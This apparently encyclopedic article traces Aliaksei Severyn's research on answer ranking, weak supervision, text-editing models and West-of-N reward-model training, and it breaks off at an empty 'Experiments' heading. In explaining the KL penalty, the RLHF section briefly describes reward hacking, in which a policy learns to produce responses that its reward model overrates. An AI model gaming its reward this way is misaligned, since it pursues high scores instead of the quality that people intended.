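# Aliaksei Severyn: research career from Trento to Google's language models

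## Doctoral work at Trento and first years at Google, 2010–2018

Aliaksei Severyn is a machine-learning researcher who works on language and has been at Google since 2015. Severyn received a doctorate that year from the University of Trento in Italy, under Alessandro Moschitti, for work on methods for ranking answers to questions and classifying opinions. At Google, Severyn worked on rankers that learn without human labels, then on text-editing models, and later on reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that people rate highly. The Org's career profile, *Aliaksei Severyn*, lists the present title as research director and principal scientist. Nearly all of Severyn's work is co-authored. The dblp bibliography page *Aliaksei Severyn* lists 19 conference papers from 2010 to 2015, all co-authored with Moschitti and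 17 with Severyn as first author.

### Ranking answers with tree kernels

Suppose a search engine receives the question "What is Mark Twain's real name?" and finds two candidate answers: (A) "Mark Twain was born Samuel Langhorne Clemens" and (B) "Mark Twain preferred the pen name to the real one". B shares four content words with the question and A only two, so a program that counts shared words ranks B first, even though only A answers the question. Learning to rank means training a model to order such candidates correctly. The model scores each question–answer pair, and training adjusts its weights until good answers score above bad ones.

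Severyn's doctoral thesis, *Modelling input texts* (2015), describes the standard ways to train a ranking model. A pointwise method classifies each pair of texts separately, for example by whether a sentence answers a question. A pairwise method trains on two candidates together and requires the better one, A, to outscore the other, B, by a safety margin ε, so that score(A) ≥ score(B) + ε. This uses more of the ordering information in the labels, but the number of training pairs can grow with the square of the number of candidates. A listwise method treats the whole candidate list as one example. Severyn thought the choice of method mattered much less than how the two texts are represented, and most of the thesis is about representation.

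The usual practice was to write features by hand: counts of shared words, shared grammatical relations and so on, with new ones for each task. A tree kernel avoids this. It takes the parse trees of two texts, which break sentences into phrases and phrases into words, and counts the fragments that the trees have in common:

K(T₁, T₂) = Σ Δ(n₁, n₂), summed over every pair of nodes with n₁ in T₁ and n₂ in T₂.

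Here Δ is the number of shared fragments that start at both nodes. In the syntactic version of the kernel, Δ is 0 if the two nodes branch differently and 1 if they sit directly above the same word. Otherwise, it is the product of (1 + Δ) over each pair of corresponding children. By this count, the phrase "buy a car" has 17 fragments. It shares 10 of them with "buy a bike": the nouns contribute 0, the article and the verb 1 each, the noun phrases 2, and the verb phrases (1 + 1)(1 + 2) = 6. The computer never has to list the fragments, whose number grows rapidly as sentences get longer.

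Severyn used tree kernels inside support vector machines (SVMs), which were slow to train on large datasets. An SVM keeps some of its training examples and classifies a new case by comparing it with each of them. It keeps more examples as the dataset grows, and training time rises roughly with the square of the dataset's size. One benchmark was semantic role labelling, in which the program must find the words that make up each argument of a verb. Standard SVM software needed 10,705 minutes, over a week, to train on a million examples of this task.

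Severyn and Moschitti first used an existing algorithm that builds the classifier in rounds, looking at only a random sample of the examples in each round. This cut the week of training to 814 minutes. They then merged the trees in the model into a single graph that stores each repeated subtree once, with a weight for how often it occurs. If "a car" appears in fifty sentences, the program compares it once. Merging cut the time to 264 minutes without changing the classifier. A paper on this work won the best student paper award at the ECML/PKDD machine-learning conference in 2011. Merging helps more when subtrees repeat often. On XML records of films, which use few distinct labels, it made training up to 77 times faster than sampling alone.

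In the last step, Severyn extracted the most heavily weighted fragments from the trained models and used them as ordinary features in a fast linear classifier, which did not need the kernel. The whole procedure took 17 minutes on four million examples, split into 40 parts and spread over ten processors, and reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 84.4. The full tree-kernel model scored 84.8 after 7.2 hours on four processors.

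The faster kernels still needed a way to relate a question to its candidate answer in order to rank well. Separate parse trees for the two don't record that "Twain" occurs in both, so Severyn and Moschitti tagged the nodes above every shared word. The kernel could then generate fragments that include the tag, and the SVM could learn which patterns of shared and unshared phrases go with a correct answer. With Massimo Nicosia, they refined the tagging by adding two classifiers. One picks out the focus of the question ("name", in the Twain case), and the other identifies the type of answer needed (a person). The system then links the focus to matching names in the candidate, so "Samuel Langhorne Clemens" would get a tag although it shares no word with the question. Severyn reports that marking the overlap improved accuracy significantly on text-pair tasks. A tree-kernel system for judging how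 close two texts are in meaning came 21st of 88 submissions at a shared task in 2013.

Severyn used the same method of adding information to the tree for opinion mining on YouTube, in a project with Olga Uryupina, Barbara Plank and Katja Filippova. The team labelled about 35,000 comments on 208 videos about tablets and cars. One comment under a review of the Motorola Xoom tablet read "iPad 2 is better. the superior apps just destroy the xoom." It has two positive words and one negative, but it is a complaint about the Xoom. A tree with tags for the product and the emotive words can show that "xoom" is the object of "destroy". Accuracy in classifying both a comment's target and its sentiment rose slightly, from 57.6% to 60.3% for tablets and from 40.0% to 41.5% for cars.

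### The convolutional networks of 2015

Tree kernels treat words as atoms, a limitation Severyn acknowledged, so "car" matches "automobile" no better than it matches "spoon". Neural networks represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar vectors. Training can also adjust those vectors to the task, which a kernel does not allow. The last research chapter of the thesis uses such networks, which none of the earlier papers had done, and the papers from it appeared in 2015.

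The network for short text pairs works as follows.

1. It replaces each word of the question with its vector and stacks the vectors in order. The result is a sentence matrix. The answer gets its own.
2. A set of filters slides along each matrix, a few neighbouring words at a time. Each filter multiplies what it covers by learned weights and outputs one number per position, which is high where a certain kind of phrase occurs. This is the convolution.
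3. Pooling reduces the output of each filter to a single number, for instance the largest. Sentences of any length thus end up as vectors of the same size.
4. The network compares the question vector with the answer vector and computes a similarity score.
5. It joins the score and the two sentence vectors into one long vector, passes this through a further layer, and outputs the probability that the answer is a good one. Sorting the candidates by that probability gives the ranking, so the method is pointwise.

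Severyn adapted the tree kernels' tag for shared words by adding a few numbers to each word vector to record whether the word also occurs in the other text. Training can adjust the effect of this overlap, whereas the tag in a tree is fixed.

Severyn tested the design on two benchmarks from TREC, the long-running evaluation programme for search technology. In one, a system picks the sentences that answer a question; in the other, it ranks tweets for a query. For answer selection, Severyn started with the similarity score alone, then added the sentence vectors, and then the overlap information. With the overlap information, the network beat the best earlier systems, including other neural networks, by a significant margin. The gain came from plain word overlap, one of the oldest signals in search, which had to be supplied to the network separately. For tweets, the network reordered the results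 of the 30 best runs from the 2012 evaluation, and Severyn counted this too as a state-of-the-art result for its day.

The sentiment network for Twitter took one text as input instead of two and classified it as positive, negative or neutral. Its architecture was fairly ordinary. Severyn presented the choice of starting weights as the main contribution, since a network with many parameters and few labelled tweets can easily settle on a poor solution. A language model first learned word vectors from unlabelled text. The network then trained on many tweets with distant labels, which come from a signal in the data, such as a smiling or frowning emoticon, instead of from a person. This is a form of weak supervision, or training on labels produced by a rule or another system. Finally, the network trained on tweets that people had labelled for SemEval-2015, that year's edition of an annual competition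 in language analysis.

The system officially ranked first of 11 teams at judging the sentiment of phrases and second of 40 at judging whole messages. Its average rank across the official test set and five older ones was the best in both tasks. It used no hand-made features, so the result is decent evidence that easily obtained labels accounted for much of its performance. Severyn returned to the idea of using such labels at Google.

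### From Trento to Google

Severyn had ties to Google several years before he took a job there. In June 2013, Rennaker (2013) announced that year's 39 fellows in *2013 Google PhD Fellowships*, and *Google Awards 39 Ph.D. Fellowships in Computer Science* (Weiss, 2013) lists Severyn as the Europe fellow in machine learning. The fellowship paid for two years of his doctorate. In his thesis acknowledgements, he also thanks supervisors from internships at Google Zurich, including Filippova, and Google London. He traces his turn to neural networks to a conversation with the language-processing researcher Ryan McDonald that "sparked my interest in Deep Learning methods", and says Nal Kalchbrenner gave him reading tips.

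According to The Org, Severyn started at Google in June 2015, two months after the date on the thesis, and did early work there on question answering, text generation and networks that summarise the snippets shown as search answers. The profile doesn't list an office, but Zurich is a reasonable guess given the internship.

Severyn's publications from these years range more widely. dblp lists him as fourth of eight authors on a 2016 paper about neural networks for parsing, led by Daniel Andor, and as co-author of three papers on training recurrent networks and generating text, with Stanislau Semeniuta as first author. He also worked with Aleksandr Chuklin and others on a 2018 study of how changes in prosody affect spoken answers to questions. Four papers from 2017 return to weak supervision. In one, Jan Deriu, Severyn and others applied it to sentiment in several languages. Two preprints,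 co-authored with Sascha Rothe and others, covered training neural networks on weakly labeled data. The fourth paper applied weak supervision to ranking.

### Learning to rank from a formula

By 2017 neural networks had transformed image and speech recognition but had done rather little for the core task of search, ranking documents for a query. One likely reason was a shortage of labels. In *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision*, Dehghani, Zamani and colleagues (2017) proposed getting the labels from BM25, a classic formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for document length. Mostafa Dehghani, a doctoral student in Amsterdam, led the work as an intern at Google Research. His coauthors were Hamed Zamani and W. Bruce Croft of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Jaap Kamps of Amsterdam, and Severyn,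 whose affiliation is again listed without a city.

The plan seems circular at first, because a student model that copies BM25 perfectly can only match it, and one that copies it badly should do worse.

The team took more than six million real queries from old AOL search logs and ran BM25 for each on two collections, one of 528,000 news articles and one of 50 million web pages. They used the top 1,000 documents for each query, with their BM25 scores, as training data. They used human relevance judgements only for testing, on 250 queries for the news collection and 200 for the web collection.

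They compared three training objectives. The "score" model tries to reproduce BM25's number for each document. The "rank" model sees two documents at a time and has the loss

max(0, ε − sign(s₁ − s₂) · (S₁ − S₂)),

where s₁ and s₂ are BM25's scores and S₁ and S₂ the network's own. Only the sign of BM25's difference enters, so the network has to agree about which document is better and may ignore by how much. The "rankprob" model predicts the probability that one document should stand above the other. Each objective ran with three kinds of input: the statistics that go into the BM25 formula, raw word counts, or word vectors that the network learned for itself.

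The table gives mean average precision, which measures how high relevant documents rank, first for the news collection and then for the web collection. BM25 itself scored 0.250 and 0.102.

| Objective | BM25's own statistics | Raw word counts | Learned word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.196 / 0.069 | 0.214 / 0.070 | 0.242 / 0.100 |
| Rank | 0.194 / 0.062 | 0.221 / 0.078 | 0.281 / 0.131 |
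| Rankprob | 0.219 / 0.070 | 0.225 / 0.089 | 0.284 / 0.139 |

Seven of the nine student models did worse than their teacher. The two that beat it combined learned word vectors with a ranking objective, and the better one improved on the teacher by over 13% on news and over 35% on web pages.

The pattern in the table largely explains how a network trained on BM25's output can outperform BM25. A network trained to reproduce BM25's exact scores also learns their many errors, while one trained only to get the order right is less sensitive to small errors in the scores. Networks given BM25's own statistics as input also learned its errors. Their training error fell almost to zero while their error on new queries stayed high, which means they had memorised the labels. Learned word vectors allowed a network to match related words that BM25 treats as different. The network also learned how much weight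 to give each word, and these weights rose with the word's rarity in the collection, a statistic it had not been given.

All this required a lot of data. When the team used fixed, pretrained word vectors from Google News instead of learning new ones, the best score on the news collection dropped to 0.188, well below BM25's.

The networks only reordered the top 2,000 documents that BM25 had already retrieved, so they improved on BM25 without replacing it. The rankprob model has to compare every candidate with every other, which Dehghani and colleagues considered impractical for real use, though the rank model came close with far less computation. A network trained only on human labels scored just 0.179 on news, but a few hundred labelled queries are far too few for a network of that size. Training on BM25's labels first and human labels afterwards raised the score to 0.291, the best of all,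 which shows how useful BM25's labels were as a first stage.

Other researchers took up at least two of the authors' closing suggestions. One was to combine several weak teachers. *Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision* (2019) did this by training rankers built on the language model BERT on several automatic signals at once. The rankers beat BM25 by a large margin on three datasets, and on two of these they also beat the best earlier systems with full human supervision. The other suggestion was to let the trained student label new data for a successor. *Generalized Weak Supervision for Neural Information Retrieval* (2023) uses this method, with the model from each round becoming the teacher in the next.

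## Text editing and small language models, 2019–2023

By 2019, the standard tool for rewriting text was the sequence-to-sequence model, which reads the whole input and then generates an output one word at a time. The design comes from machine translation, where nearly every word of the output is new, but in grammar correction most of the output is copied from the input. Correcting "Guess when was I borned" takes one swap and one changed word, yet a sequence-to-sequence model also generates "guess" and "when" from scratch. Generating every word in sequence is slow, and the model needs many training examples. It can also insert text that the input does not support, an error called hallucination. Severyn and colleagues at Google instead developed text-editing models, which predict changes to the input and copy the rest.

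The group was fairly stable, with Eric Malmi, Jonathan Mallinson, Sebastian Krause, Sascha Rothe and Jakub Adamek recurring in the author lists. Much the same people later wrote West-of-N, a 2024 paper on training reward models. Severyn had been first author of most of the Trento papers, but of none that dblp lists from 2019 to 2023, and was usually listed last or near the end. *Text Generation with Text-Editing Models* (Malmi, Dong and colleagues, 2022), the outline of a conference tutorial, describes Severyn as the leader of an applied research team at Google Switzerland.

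### LaserTagger

*Encode, Tag, Realize* (Malmi, Krause and colleagues, 2019) introduced LaserTagger, the group's first text-editing model, designed for tasks such as sentence fusion (merging two sentences into one). LaserTagger tags each input word KEEP or DELETE, and can attach to either tag a phrase to insert before the word. A few fixed rules then turn the tags into text.

A blog post by Malmi and Krause (2020), *Encode, Tag and Realize*, has an example in which the model replaces ". Turing" with "and he". Spelled out for the input "Turing was born in 1912. Turing died in 1954.", the tags would be:

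| Input | Tag | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Turing | KEEP | Turing |
| was | KEEP | was |
| born | KEEP | born |
| in | KEEP | in |
| 1912 | KEEP | 1912 |
| . | DELETE, adding "and he" | and he |
| Turing | DELETE | |
| died | KEEP | died |
| in | KEEP | in |
| 1954 | KEEP | 1954 |
| . | KEEP | . |

The last column reads "Turing was born in 1912 and he died in 1954." Only two of its words are new.

About a tenth of the fusion examples need the two sentences in the opposite order, so the team added a SWAP tag for the first full stop. The tag lets LaserTagger turn "Dylan won Nobel prize. Dylan is an American musician." into "Dylan, an American musician, won Nobel prize." Removing it lowered the share of fusions that exactly matched the reference from 53.8% to 46.4%.

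The added phrases come from a list of 500, so each word has about 1,000 possible tags. To make the list, the team compared every input in the training data with its target and found the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. The rest of the target was text that had to be added. The team kept the phrases that the most examples needed. For fusion, these are mostly punctuation, pronouns and connectives like "however" and "although".

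Finding the best possible list is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always succeeds. Adding phrases one at a time, based on how many more examples each one covers, doesn't work well either. An opening bracket is almost useless until the closing bracket is also on the list, so this method would tend to skip both.

Next, the program converts each training target into a row of tags. It starts with DELETE on every input word and moves through both texts from left to right. If the current words match, the tag becomes KEEP. If they don't, the program checks whether the target continues with a listed phrase and then the input word. If so, the word gets KEEP plus the phrase, and otherwise it stays deleted. In the Turing case, this would attach "and he" to "died", which gives the same sentence. The team dropped examples that needed an unlisted phrase. The list covered 85% of the fusion data,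 but only 40% of the grammar data and 31% of the data for splitting long sentences, where many targets contained unrelated edits.

The tagger is built on BERT. One version predicts all the tags at once. A slower, autoregressive version predicts them in order, taking the previous tag into account each time. The baseline was a sequence-to-sequence model whose encoder, the part that reads the input, had the same BERT architecture and pretrained starting weights.

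The table compares them on four tasks. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human summary, and F0.5 measures the accuracy of corrections, with more weight on avoiding false ones. LaserTagger's summarising score comes from its faster version, and its other scores come from the autoregressive version.

| Task | Examples | Measure | Sequence-to-sequence | LaserTagger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusing sentences | 4.5 million | Exact matches, % | 53.6 | 53.8 |
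| Splitting sentences | 1 million | Exact matches, % | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| Summarising | 26,000 | ROUGE-L | 52.7 | 81.9 |
| Correcting grammar | 4,384 | F0.5 | 6.9 | 40.5 |

LaserTagger and the baseline perform about equally with a million or more training examples, but with a few thousand the baseline barely works. Trained on only 29 examples of sentence splitting, LaserTagger got 5.2% of the test cases exactly right. *Felix* (Mallinson, Severyn and colleagues, 2020) later reported that the baseline still led LaserTagger by 43.7% to 38.5% with 45,000 fusion examples, but fell to zero with 4,500, where LaserTagger scored 25.7%. LaserTagger's grammar score was also well below the 64.2 achieved by the best system in the 2019 competition, though that system's developers had added 100 million synthetic examples to the training data.

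The fast version of LaserTagger took 13 milliseconds to process a single input on a graphics processor, compared with 1,773 milliseconds for the baseline. For a batch of 32 inputs, the times were 149 milliseconds and 27 seconds. The autoregressive version took 535 milliseconds for one input, which was only about three times faster than the baseline. The hundredfold speed-up that the team advertised therefore applies only to the fast version, which scored slightly lower on fusion than the autoregressive one (52.2% compared with 53.8%).

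The team also read the worst outputs of both systems. The baseline invented words, repeated whole phrases and in one case changed "512 bytes" to "256 bytes". Most of these errors are impossible or unlikely for LaserTagger because it can only insert what is on its list. But it can still reverse a sentence's meaning by deleting words. It shortened a sentence about an article noting that the postal service was "in no way responsible" for an air crash to a statement that the service was responsible. The team did not count how often each kind of error occurred.

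A short list also lets engineers fix some errors without retraining the system, as Yue Dong explained in *Controllable Generation*, slides for a 2023 version of the tutorial. If a system that rewrites search queries learns to replace "he" with "Barack Obama" in questions about other people, engineers can delete the name from the list.

### FELIX

LaserTagger could not reorder words freely or add a phrase that was missing from its list. FELIX removed both limits. Severyn and Mallinson, then an intern from the University of Edinburgh, contributed equally to it, with Malmi and Guillermo Garrido as coauthors. *Introducing FELIX* (Mallinson and Severyn, 2021) illustrates the method with "There are 3 layers in the walls of the heart", which FELIX simplifies in three steps.

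1. Tagging: a model marks each word for keeping or deletion and marks the places that need new words. Here it keeps "3 layers" and "the heart".
2. Reordering: each kept word points to the word that should come next. Following the pointers gives "the heart", a gap, and "3 layers".
3. Insertion: a second model fills the gap, for instance with "has".

Each step processes all the words in parallel, and Mallinson and Severyn report a 90-fold speed-up over sequence-to-sequence models. The insertion model needs little new data because it is a BERT model, and BERT was originally trained largely to fill in hidden words. Its input also includes the deleted words, in brackets, which made its insertions much more accurate.

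FELIX can insert any word, so in principle it can produce any target. Mallinson and colleagues reported that LaserTagger could reproduce only 37% of the targets in a text-simplification dataset and 17% in the summarising dataset, although the LaserTagger team had reported 89% for the summarising data with a list of the same size. Because FELIX's insertions are unrestricted, nobody can vet them in advance, but the words it copies from the input are still not made up.

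On fusion, FELIX got 61.3% of outputs exactly right, against 53.8% for LaserTagger and 63.9% for BERT2BERT, a sequence-to-sequence model from earlier work by Rothe, Shashi Narayan and Severyn. With only 450 training examples, FELIX scored 17.0%, LaserTagger 12.3% and BERT2BERT zero. On text simplification, FELIX scored 38.1 on SARI, which credits correct additions, deletions and copying, against 37.9 for the best earlier system.

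Reordering mattered a lot for some tasks and little for others. When repairing machine translations from English into German, FELIX lowered the error rate from 24.5 to 21.9, but without its reordering step it raised the rate to 29.1. A system built specifically for this task reached 18.1, much better than any of the general-purpose models. On fusion, a version of FELIX that replaced free reordering with LaserTagger's SWAP tag scored 63.4%, two points above the full model.

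### EdiT5 and the grammar check in Google Search

FELIX fills its gaps in a single pass, so the second new word cannot depend on the first. EdiT5 (Mallinson, Adamek, Malmi and Severyn, 2022) generates the inserted words one at a time but still tags and reorders the input in parallel.

To turn "A long user query" into "The user query is very long", EdiT5 deletes "A" and reorders the rest into "user query long". Its decoder, the part that generates text, then outputs a position and the words that belong there: "The" at position 0 and "is very" at position 2. The probability of an output is the product of the three steps:

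P(output | input) = P(tags | input) × P(order | tags, input) × Π P(insertionᵢ | earlier insertions, order, tags, input).

Only the last factor requires step-by-step generation. This takes an average of 4.6 steps in grammar correction, compared with 24.7 for writing out the full sentence, and 5.8 steps in fusion, compared with 41.1.

EdiT5 starts from the weights of T5, a general-purpose Google model that turns one text into another. The team cut T5's decoder from twelve layers to one, which makes each step faster as well. They also tested a T5 with a one-layer decoder and no editing, so it is possible to see where the speed comes from. These are the results on grammar correction:

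| Model | F0.5 | Mean time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| T5 base | 72.4 | 35.5 |
| T5 base, one-layer decoder | 71.8 | 4.7 |
| FELIX | 63.5 | 1.8 |
| EdiT5 base | 71.6 | 1.8 |
| EdiT5 large | 72.9 | 4.1 |

Shrinking the decoder made T5 more than seven times faster, and editing added a further factor of about 2.6. EdiT5 is the best choice in the table when only a few milliseconds are available, and it is eight points more accurate than FELIX in the same time. When time is unlimited, a T5 with 11 billion parameters does better than any of them, scoring 75.9.

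EdiT5 also outperformed T5 when there was little training data. Trained on 450 sentence-fusion examples, it got 28.6% exactly right, compared with 10.7% for T5. This depended on an extra round of training in which EdiT5 learned to repair artificially damaged sentences, without which it scored 1.9%.

Text editing helps little when input and output share few words. In translation, EdiT5 would have to generate the entire output step by step and would save no time. Mallinson and colleagues calculated that, to break even with the T5 with the small decoder, EdiT5 has to save about four steps on an input of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and seven on one of 512. In their tutorial, Malmi and colleagues make the average overlap between source and target a key test of whether to try text editing. They also note that text editing is harder in heavily inflected languages, where an edit often needs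 to change a word's ending but the model's tokens may not divide the word there. The presenters had developed half of the methods they covered, so they were hardly neutral, but they also advised on when not to use them.

Grammar correction, where the output overlaps heavily with the input, is the only clearly documented use of text editing in a product. In 2020, Malmi and Krause wrote that LaserTagger could make voice answers shorter and less repetitive "in some services", without naming one. In *Grammar checking at Google Search scale*, Malmi and Adamek (2023) report that Google Search uses EdiT5 to correct a sentence when the user adds "grammar check" to the query. They list Severyn, Mallinson and Krause among the key contributors.

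The Search system uses two EdiT5 models. One proposes a correction and the other checks whether the result is grammatical, and the user sees the correction only if it passes. Much of the work went into the training data, where the "correct" sentences often contained errors or needless rephrasing. The team had a large language model rewrite these targets, then retrained it on the cleaner versions. Because the model sometimes fixed only some of the errors in a sentence, the team ran the targets through it a second time. They then trained EdiT5 on the results. This is distillation, in which a small student model is trained on the outputs of a large teacher. It resembles the weak supervision of 2017, with a language model in place of the BM25 formula.

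The group had built large correction models before. For *A Simple Recipe for Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction*, Rothe, Mallinson and colleagues (2021) generated synthetic errors in many languages and trained models of up to 11 billion parameters on them. After further training on real corrections, the models beat the previous best results in English, Czech, German and Russian. The same five people are the inventors on a Google patent for training models on corrupted copies of correct sentences (Krause, Rothe and colleagues, 2026). Google applied for the patent in June 2021, and it was published in May 2026.

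### Small models and large ones

Two further papers applied the teacher–student relationship to more general language models. Both had interns as first authors, Lucie Charlotte Magister of Cambridge on one and Giorgos Vernikos of the Swiss university EPFL on the other. Mallinson, Adamek, Malmi and Severyn coauthored both.

Early in 2022, researchers found that large language models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters solved fewer when they did this, because their steps were mostly illogical. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) asked whether a small model could learn the skill from a large model's written reasoning.

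The teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, or OpenAI's GPT-3. The team gave it eight worked examples, followed by a question from an existing dataset and the correct answer, and had it write the reasoning. They discarded any reasoning that ended in a wrong answer and trained a T5 student model to produce the remaining reasoning and the answer from the question alone. Giving the teacher the answer in advance raised its share of correct solutions on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 60% to 79%. In the cases the team checked, PaLM had mostly repaired a wrong or missing step rather than just adding the correct answer to bad reasoning.

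On GSM8K, the largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, solved 8.1% of the problems after training on answers alone, 19.9% after training on reasoning written by people, and 22.0% after training on PaLM's reasoning. With a calculator to correct its arithmetic, the model trained on PaLM's reasoning reached 38.2%, while PaLM solved 56.9% without one. A T5 with 220 million parameters, trained on PaLM's reasoning, matched the 11-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone.

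The method did not help on every task. On StrategyQA, which tests common sense and factual knowledge, Magister and colleagues write that it raised accuracy from 68.1% to 72.0%, but according to their table, the 72.0% came from training on human-written reasoning. Training on reasoning from PaLM gave 67.2% and from GPT-3 63.8%, both below the baseline. A student model trained to track two coin flips scored 86.7% on three, against a baseline of 13.1%, but slightly below the baseline on four. These numbers are small by later standards, but researchers still study the technique, as in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026).

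The second paper, *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023), reversed the roles by using a small model to correct a large one. The large model, usually a PaLM with 62 billion parameters, produced five candidate answers to each input. A T5 with 250 million parameters received the input and all five candidates, and learned to produce the target text. It could choose a candidate, combine several or change them. The method needs only the large model's outputs, not its weights, so it also suits commercial models that customers can reach only over the internet.

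The table shows the scores for the large model alone, for the same small T5 trained without the candidates, and for the two together. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. The large model for translation was XGLM, which has 2.9 billion parameters.

| Task and measure | Large model | Small model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction (F0.5) | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Restaurant descriptions from data (ROUGE-L) | 45.6 | 52.8 | 53.4 |
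| Summarising articles (ROUGE-L) | 22.4 | 31.4 | 30.7 |
| English to German (BLEU) | 17.3 | 23.3 | 25.2 |

The corrector always improved on the large model, but its gains over the small model, the harder test, were modest. In summarising, the candidates slightly worsened the results, probably because they were poor. Translation, the worst case for text editing, showed a clear gain. The corrector receives candidates already in German, so it again starts with text close to the target.

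The corrector also made results less sensitive to the choice of examples in the prompt. Across three sets of examples, PaLM's grammar score ranged from 56.2 to 59.9, while the corrected score ranged from 62.3 to 62.9. Without retraining, the same corrector raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter PaLM from 48.6 to 61.9. It did not help the largest PaLM, which scored 65.4 alone and 65.2 with it, so the "giants" in the paper's title are mid-sized models. A corrector with 11 billion parameters scored only half a point higher than a plain T5 of that size. Vernikos and colleagues relied on automatic scores because they could not afford a large human evaluation, and they note that the extra step adds some time.

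They also tried choosing one of the five candidates. A selector with access to the target could pick the closest candidate, which would raise PaLM's grammar score from 59.9 to 63.9, more than the corrector achieved. A practical selector, which picked the candidate most similar to the others, lowered the score to 58.9.

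## Synthetic preferences for training reward models, 2024

Vernikos and colleagues had no good way to pick the best of five candidate answers without seeing the target text. A reward model is meant to do this: it takes a prompt and a response, and outputs a score for how much people would like the response. In 2024, Severyn and four coauthors published West-of-N, a method for improving a reward model with training data that the model largely labels itself.

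Alizée Pace, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, led the work as a Google intern. Mallinson, Malmi and Krause, from the text-editing group, were coauthors, and Severyn was last author. Pace's doctoral thesis, *Predictions, Policies, Rewards* (2025), is mostly about medical decisions but has a chapter on reward models trained on synthetic data. In the acknowledgements, Pace thanks Severyn and Krause, among others, for "supervision and guidance".

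### How RLHF works

RLHF usually begins with an SFT model, a language model fine-tuned on good example responses. The model writes two responses to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Suppose the prompt is a Reddit post to summarize, by someone who wants to learn whether his girlfriend likes roses without spoiling a surprise. Summary A states his question accurately, while summary B is longer and garbled, so the rater prefers A. The prompt, the two responses and the choice make up one preference pair.

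The reward model has to turn many such choices into scores. The standard link between the two is the Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A beats B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))),

where x is the prompt and r is the score. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the model to minimise −log P for the choices people made. With a one-point lead for A, this loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

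In the last stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)),

where y is a response sampled from the policy π, and π_SFT is the SFT model. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the second term is known as the KL penalty. If the policy has become 100 times more likely than the SFT model to write some response, the logarithm is 4.6. With β at 0.05, the value in the West-of-N experiments, that response loses 0.23 points of reward.

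The penalty is there because reward models make mistakes. A policy trained to score well may learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. These responses tend to be unlike anything the SFT model would generate.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. It generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This needs no reinforcement learning, but each answer takes N times as much computation to produce.

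Both uses depend on the reward model, and the human comparisons used to train it are slow and expensive to collect. They are also often off-policy, meaning the responses in them came from another model. A reward model trained on them can become very good at judging text that the policy would never produce. When developing Llama 2, Meta dealt with this by collecting new human comparisons of responses from the latest policy, but this requires paying for new labels every round.

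### How West-of-N makes new pairs

Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, in *West-of-N*, replaced the new human comparisons with a model's own. The procedure is as follows.

1. Train a base preference model on the available pairs. The team mostly used a model that reads two responses side by side and outputs "A" or "B", because such models tend to be more accurate than models that score one response at a time.
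2. For each unlabelled prompt, sample N responses from the SFT model or the latest policy.
3. Use the base model to find the best and the worst of the N.
4. Store these two as a new preference pair, with the best labelled as preferred, and throw the rest away.
5. Filter the pairs. One filter drops those where the base model is unsure of the order, and another drops those that the policy was unlikely to write.
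6. Train a new reward model on the original pairs and the synthetic ones together. This model scores single responses, as RLHF requires.

With 64 responses there are 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 possible pairs, far too many to compare for every prompt, so the team ran an elimination tournament instead. The first round uses 32 comparisons to split the responses into winners and losers. Another 31 comparisons among the winners find the best response, and 31 among the losers find the worst, for a total of 94. For N responses the total is 3N/2 − 2, so doubling N roughly doubles the number of comparisons.

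West-of-N gets confident labels mainly by choosing which responses to compare. A base model that can't tell the 30th-best summary from the 31st may still correctly rank the best above the worst. Confidence matters because the plan, like the BM25 experiment of 2017, looks circular. In ordinary self-training, a model labels new data and then trains on all of it, which mainly reinforces its existing predictions. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) makes this point about reward models and keeps only labels above a confidence threshold.

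### When the labels are right

Pace and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the base model's probability that one response beats another is always within ε of the true probability, then as N goes to infinity, the label on a West-of-N pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or at least 0.90 when ε is 0.05.

The proof starts with a pair whose true preference is certain (P* = 1). The base model gives this pair a probability of at least 1 − ε. With unlimited samples, West-of-N finds the pair with the highest probability under the base model, so that probability is also at least 1 − ε. The true probability for that pair can be lower by at most ε, so it is at least 1 − 2ε.

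The first assumption, an error bound that holds for every pair, is very strong. The base model for Reddit summaries agreed with human raters on 72.5% of test pairs, but this average does not limit the worst error. The method also selects extreme responses, and a response can rank first out of 64 because it is excellent or because the base model scores it too high. If the base model is off by 0.4 on a single pair, ε is at least 0.4 and the guarantee falls to 0.20, which is worse than chance.

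The second assumption is that each prompt has a pair whose true preference is certain. This may not hold, because two short summaries of one post may be near-paraphrases, and people disagree even about quite different ones. If the clearest preference for a prompt is only 80% certain, the same proof gives 0.80 − 2ε, or 0.70 in the example. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with finite scores, no preference is certain, though a lead of 4.6 points gives 99%. The theorem also describes only the limit as N goes to infinity, so it doesn't show how close 64 samples come. It is better read as an explanation of why extreme pairs should have cleaner labels than as a guarantee.

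The team therefore also used GPT-4 to check the labels. Label accuracy rose with N and eventually passed that of human-labeled pairs on which the raters had been confident.

### Experiments

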